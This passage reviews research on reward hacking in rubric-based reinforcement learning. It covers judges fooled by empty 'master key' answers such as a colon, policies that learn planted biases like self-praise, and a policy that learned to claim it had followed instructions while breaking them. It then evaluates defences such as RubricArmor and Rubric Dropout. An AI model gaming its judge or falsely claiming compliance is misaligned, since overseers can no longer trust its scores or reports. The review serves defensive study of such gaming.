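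A better training judge reduced the damage without eliminating it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. On HealthBench conversations, the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b lost 0.24 points. This smaller loss seems more likely to be due to its answers growing less on those conversations than to HealthBench's larger share of penalties, the explanation given in the paper for the weaker effects there. The penalties can't explain these ratings because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges in this comparison weren't given them.

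The team didn't retrain a policy with more weight on errors and padding. Until someone does, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Judges that accept a colon

Judges can make much cruder errors than missing half of a criterion. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and only had to check whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

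The team then tested a range of judges on ten such responses, which they call master keys: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The questions came from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. None of the responses answers the question, so every acceptance is an error. The team also measured how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

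| Judge | Master keys accepted, average (%) | Highest rate for one key on one test set (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | Not reported |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | Not reported |

Qwen2.5-72B agrees with people almost as well as GPT-4o does, but it accepts two-thirds of these empty responses. A test on ordinary answers can't reveal this, because an untrained policy hardly ever answers with only a colon. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B judges have good accuracy and accept fairly few empty responses, while the largest judges accept more.

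Having judges write out their reasoning and take a majority vote over five samples did not reliably protect them. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter judge from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge helped far more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. Zhao and colleagues also brought acceptance close to zero by fine-tuning judges on 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers.

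These judges failed at checking responses against a reference answer, which should be easier than applying a rubric. But the tests fed the responses to the judges directly, so apart from the collapsed run, they don't show which of these flaws a policy would discover.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine that with the judge's weakness in one number, the exposure of a pattern:

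$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

A pattern's exposure is N × p × f, the expected number of rewarded answers per training step that show it. N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The runs had 256 rollouts per step. If the policy writes a lone "{" in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 2.3. If "Thought process:" appears in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 6.1. The policy should therefore exploit "Thought process:" first, even though the judge accepts the bracket at a higher rate.

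The Columbia University team tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy and judges that compared its answers with a reference. They studied 14 kinds of pattern, including instructions addressed to the grader and bare claims that the answer is correct. The policy produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with some of the patterns mixed in, at rates from 0.3% to 4%. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps.

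The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2.

The team recorded its predictions for ten more runs in advance. In six, they planted two patterns chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time. In the other four, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three. In the run where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's answers, so the pattern hardly raised a rollout's reward above its group's average.

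A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. One verifier scored 97.9% on accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was derived from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, probably because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Tricking the judge is therefore rewarded most on problems where the policy rarely earns a reward honestly. This is another reason for OpenAI's advice to choose tasks on which the model already succeeds sometimes.

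The predictions depend on a list of known patterns, which couldn't have included the fake platform policy that a Llama model invented in the Meta and Yale experiment. The three runs without planted patterns also showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and results from a policy of 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence of what a larger one might find. Newer judges can still be flawed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%.

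### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

In mathematics, a program can tell an accepted trick from a correct answer. With a rubric, a developer usually can't say when real improvement ends and exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

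$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where r_clean is an ordinary judge's score under the rubric, b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose an answer about warfarin has a clean score of 0.6. If it ends with "This answer covers everything you need" and the planted bias favours self-praise, its reward is 1.1, higher than a perfect answer without the boast could earn if clean scores stop at 1.

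The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They planted one bias per run, testing four biases on each of two tasks, instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and HealthBench. The biases favoured certain words, kind closing phrases, self-praise, or a fixed format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The onset of exploitation is the step at which the reward has pulled away from the clean score and the feature has become common among the highest-scoring answers.

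| Task | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Kind closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces both. The order of the onsets fits this conclusion within each task but not quite across the two tasks, since the run with the highest odds ratio (1.09) has only the third-earliest onset. There are also only six runs, and Lyu and colleagues' results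 suggest that how often the policy produced the feature at the start may also matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature's rarity explains the two runs that had no onset.

After onset, most policies adopted the feature quickly. The format took longer, probably because it was harder to write. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

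Exploitation also made the policy less capable. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, but one trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7, and the policies trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 without the bias and 23.7 with it. Arena-Hard scores did not show the same consistent drop. The self-praising HealthBench policy scored 8.5, compared with 10.6 for the policy trained without a planted bias, but the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for its counterpart. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the tricks also raise the scores given by Arena-Hard's judge.

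A half-point bonus is probably larger than most natural biases, though the order of the onsets stayed the same when the team set α to 0.3 or 1.0. The clean score also reflects whatever biases the Qwen3.5-27B judge already has.

Because the onset of exploitation is known in CHERRL, the paper could test methods for finding it from the training log alone. It introduces an agent that compares early and late answers, forms a guess about the trick, and counts how often it appears. The better of the agent's two versions missed the onset by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for Claude Code, a general programming agent, running on the same underlying model. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from fixed steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Every run contained exactly one planted bias, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms or how well the agent handles several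 biases at once. The timing of any such check matters, because a developer who inspected only the first 400 steps would have seen little sign that either policy was about to start adding self-praise to its answers.

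## Measures against exploitation

A developer can try to prevent exploitation by filling in what the rubric omits before training, by making the judge harder to fool so that it gives fewer wrong verdicts, or by changing the reward from step to step while the policy trains. Two such measures are using a stronger judge and having a model revise the rubric during training. Four papers published between May and October 2026 test others.

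### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before a policy can find them. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
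3. The training judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the stated fault is real and serious.
4. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to seven times, stopping early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. For the warfarin question, the attacker might write an answer that meets all four criteria but recommends aspirin. The repair would add a criterion against painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. Online elicitation can add such a criterion only after the mistake appears in a rollout.

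The team used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, for every role except the training judge, which was GPT-4.1-mini. On nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy in identifying the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the initial rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without a deliberate fault. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics, which went from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

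The gain depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, a stronger writer. RubricArmor requires each criterion to state the facts needed to judge it, so part of the gain on JudgeBench may come from giving the model several more attempts to work out the right answer.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and average scores on HealthBench-Hard, both in percent. "Best other" is the highest score among policies trained with three competing methods.

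| Policy and test | Before training | Initial rubrics | Best other | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

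RubricArmor beats the next-best method in every row, by at most 1.5 points. GPT-4.1 judged all these tests and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training rewards, so the policies may have learned preferences that the two share. The paper reasonably calls the results indirect evidence against reward hacking. Tracking the training reward and a reference judge's score through the same run would give more direct evidence.

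The extra model calls come before training, so they add no compute to each training step. More than half of the prompts stopped after three rounds without an accepted revision, and most of the compute is used in the first three rounds. For many prompts, the attacker apparently never found a gap that led to a repair. The rubric may have been sound, or Flash-Lite may have been too weak an attacker. *ImpossibleRubrics* attacked rubrics with the much stronger Claude Opus 5, and its benchmark would be a good test of the repaired ones.

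### Giving the judge less to decide

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei use programs for parts of the judge's work. They trained a policy to answer questions about images such as charts, documents and geometry problems.

If a criterion concerns a definite value, the judge copies that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one, which the judge isn't given. For a question about when a chart peaks, the judge might copy "6:15 pm" and the program would match it to 18:15. For other criteria, the judge compares the answer with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge is never given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. In the judge's training data, 61% of the criteria had a program check.

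To train the judge, the team had several frontier models score about 18,000 answers and used the median score on each criterion as the label. Taking the median doesn't remove mistakes that most of the models share. On 1,000 held-out examples, the untrained judge agreed with the labels on 71.7% of criteria. Supervised fine-tuning raised agreement to 94.3% and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%, so training on the labels mattered far more than the choice of training method.

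The team also wrote 1,000 bad answers to measure how often the judge gave undeserved credit. Some were adversarial and used tricks such as replacing the answer with impressive jargon. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit, no final answer | Wrong credit, plausible but wrong | Wrong credit, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
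| Also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Has unrestricted access, including correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Decides everything without a program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

These judges differ little in accuracy on ordinary answers, just as agreement with people did not show which judges accept a lone colon as an answer. The precautions reduce wrong credit by a few points, but much of it remains. On adversarial answers, wrong credit was more common for criteria with a program check (21.4%) than for the others (13.7%). Even when the program compares a value correctly, the result can be wrong if the judge extracted a value that the answer never gave.

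Yu and colleagues also changed the scoring rule so that an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under the weights in Rubrics as Rewards, a warfarin answer without the bleeding warning could still get 66% of the reward, but under this rule it would get none. However, one wrong verdict by the judge on an essential criterion can now erase the whole reward. And if every rollout omits the warning, they all get zero, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

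On 15 image benchmarks, the policy averaged 73.5 before training. Training on each of three datasets with an ordinary verifiable reward raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while the full method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Programs scored the fixed-form answers and GPT-4o-mini scored the open-ended ones, so the gain doesn't depend on the training judge's scores. However, the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' results.

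The experiment also compares against a reward that had no rubric, and it changes the criteria, the judge and the aggregation all at once. The team didn't report training a policy against the weaker judges in the audit. Giving credit wrongly less often should matter over hundreds of updates, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

Most of the added expense comes before policy training, when frontier models write the rubrics and score the judge's examples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair a poor rubric, and for medical advice it would have fewer definite values to check. A program can check a dose or a date, but the judge must still decide whether an answer conveys urgency.

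### Judges that run programs

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) present ReVeR, a judge that chooses which criteria need a program and can write and run up to three short Python programs per answer before giving its verdicts. In one test, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose the right answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which reads the answers without running code, wrote the same criterion but chose the wrong answer in all six.

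The rubric contains hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score from 0 to 100. ReVeR combines them so that hard rules always come first:

$$r = n + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where n is the number of hard rules the answer satisfies and p̄ is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so an answer that satisfies three hard rules beats any answer that satisfies two. But all hard rules count equally. If both the bleeding warning and a word limit are hard rules, missing one costs as much as missing the other.

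Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against ReVeR and two judges without tools, Rubric-ARM and OpenRubrics' Rubric-RM. MulDimIF and IFEval both test whether answers follow precise instructions. The last column shows how many of the 541 IFEval answers end by claiming to have followed the instructions. The other figures are percentages.

| Judge in training | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Claims of compliance |
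|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 56 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer also trained by reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 2 |

The policy trained against Rubric-ARM learned to write that it had followed instructions while following them less often. On MulDimIF, it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, compared with 4% before training. Its Arena-Hard score still rose by 9 points, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen the policy that was worst at following instructions.

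Liu and Wang argue that ReVeR is protected because a program's count doesn't change when an answer claims to comply. The argument makes sense for word limits and capital letters. But Rubric-RM has no tools, and the policy trained against it hardly ever claimed compliance, so a lack of tools can't fully explain such claims. The judges also differ in their base models, their rubrics, and whether they compare answers or score them separately. Training a policy against ReVeR with Python switched off would show how much the programs contribute.

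Running the programs takes little compute, with a limit of three seconds each, but generating the judgments takes more. The median judgment in ReVeR's training data has about 3,100 tokens, while the policy's answers in the GRPO runs were limited to 2,048. The judge may therefore generate more tokens than the policy, although it is a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters.

ReVeR's rubrics still contained only 31% of the criteria that experts had written for everyday chat prompts, and 47% for instruction-following prompts. Reinforcement learning raised the rubrics' average accuracy in identifying the better answer from 68.1% to 69.1%, but lowered their coverage of the experts' criteria to 27% and 39%. The rubric-writing model had learned to replace explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. These qualities are graded by degree,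 so they produce fewer ties between two answers, and the training gave no reward for a tie. Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW also train their rubric writers on known preferences, and may have the same problem.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three, and leaves the rubric and judge unchanged. It scores all 16 rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy a "well organized" criterion then gets credit for it only some of the time.

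The paper explains the effect with a small calculation. Let δ_k be the verdict on criterion k for one rollout minus the group's average verdict, and let u be the weighted sum of these differences. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{drop}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_{\text{drop}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

On average, dropout only shrinks the signal, and GRPO's normalization largely undoes that. Dropout also adds noise, which is greatest when a rollout's advantage comes from a single criterion. For example, if two rollouts are both 4 points above average, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each, then dropout at f = 0.5 reduces both advantages to 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The signal is therefore steadier for broad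 improvements than for tricks that exploit one criterion.

The same noise also affects a criterion that deserves its weight. Whenever the criterion for the bleeding warning is dropped, an answer that omits the warning loses no reward. The paper mentions protecting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but doesn't test it. It also presents the calculation as motivation for the method, not as proof of why it works.

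### Rise and fall outside the training prompts

To see whether higher rewards meant better answers, Yang and colleagues tested their Qwen3 policies every 20 steps on prompts and criteria that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different company, served as the reference judge. Policies trained on medical prompts were tested on HealthBench-Hard, and those trained on science prompts were tested on ResearchQA, which asks about research topics. The paper calls these tests out of distribution, although they covered the same broad subjects as the training data, and the science training data came from other ResearchQA questions.

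When the 8-billion-parameter medical policy was trained without dropout, its score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The science policy's score from Claude fell much more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then all of its answers were reaching the length limit, so cut-off answers may account for some of the loss.

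The next table gives Claude's scores in percent. Apart from the peak, each is an average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Peak without dropout | Late score without dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
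| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the largest science run, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, so dropout prevented about a quarter of the loss. GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 29.5% of the criteria by Claude's standard, down from 37.3%. The advantage of dropout persisted when the 8-billion-parameter runs continued for two full passes through the data.

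In every row, the policy without dropout scored higher at its peak than either dropout policy did late in training. The peak is the best of 30 noisy measurements, so it somewhat overstates the policy's performance, but stopping at the right time still seems to help more than dropout does. Developers could find that time by occasionally checking the policy with a reference judge, and the self-internalization gap might let them find it without a judge. Dropout is more useful when they can't tell when to stop.

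The medical gains are also uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which was trained twice and had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The first is 3 points above the score of the run without dropout, and the second is slightly below it. The science gains are more convincing, since all six dropout runs did better than the runs without dropout.

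Dropping criteria adds no judge calls, because GPT-4o-mini assesses the full rubric in one request. In the team's experiments, dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, while dropping 60% did slightly worse than no dropout on the medical prompts. The paper reports no loss on the training prompts, where all 8-billion-parameter medical policies kept about 98% of the full reward. But GPT-4o-mini gave those scores, so they can't show that the answers stayed equally good.

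Dropout works less well when several criteria ask for nearly the same thing. With three such criteria, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. A variant, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the shared requirement disappears about half the time. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the second pair of runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the first pair, Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout.

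Dropout removes criteria regardless of their quality. One training rubric, on a common elbow injury in small children, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses of each of two names for the condition. Dropping these criteria half the time still rewards a policy for stuffing its answers with set phrases, so a developer would do better to delete them.

### Independent checks and combinations

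None of the four papers had people rate the trained policies' answers. They differ in how independent their other checks were:

| Measure | Source of the training reward | Check on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1, from the same company |
| Robust rubric rewards | Programs and a judge trained on frontier models' verdicts | Programs, and GPT-4o-mini for open-ended answers |
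| ReVeR | ReVeR | Programs for precise instructions, a model judge for Arena-Hard |
| Rubric Dropout | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from another company |

Only Rubric Dropout tracked the scores of a reference judge from another model family throughout training, which revealed the decline. That judge, Claude, graded the answers against a rubric, so its score could miss faults that no criterion covered, as the panel's rubric scores did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The program checks for ReVeR and the robust rubric rewards are harder to exploit, but they cover the parts of an answer that least need a judge.

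The papers compare their methods with close alternatives, not with one another. RubricArmor compares its method with other ways of writing rubrics, using the same prompts and judge. Rubric Dropout's closest comparison is with POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. A slightly simplified version of POW3R, with otherwise the same training, had a late medical score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified reward and 30.1 for 50% dropout. The two 4-billion-parameter runs with identical settings differed by 3.1 points, so the 1.2-point gap between POW3R and the unmodified reward is weak evidence that reweighting does harm. RubricArmor and Rubric Dropout both report HealthBench-Hard scores, but they use different judges and scoring rules, so those scores can't be used to rank the two methods.

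*Rubric Armor* describes its repairs as complementary to dropout, but none of the four papers tests a combination of these measures. Dropout and RubricArmor's repairs may be hard to combine. Dropout had about 30 criteria per medical prompt to choose from, many of them repetitive, while RubricArmor's rubrics for JudgeBench average fewer than five and are written not to overlap. If at least three criteria must remain, dropout could remove only one or two, and each might be the only one that catches a particular fault. Checking values with a program should be easier to add to either method, because it changes how the judge reaches a verdict without changing the list of criteria.

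*Rubric Dropout* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in every training run, but in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit far more often than gpt-oss-120b. Dropout might add little with a stronger judge that avoids most of these errors, so a comparison between dropout and paying for a better judge would be more useful to most developers.
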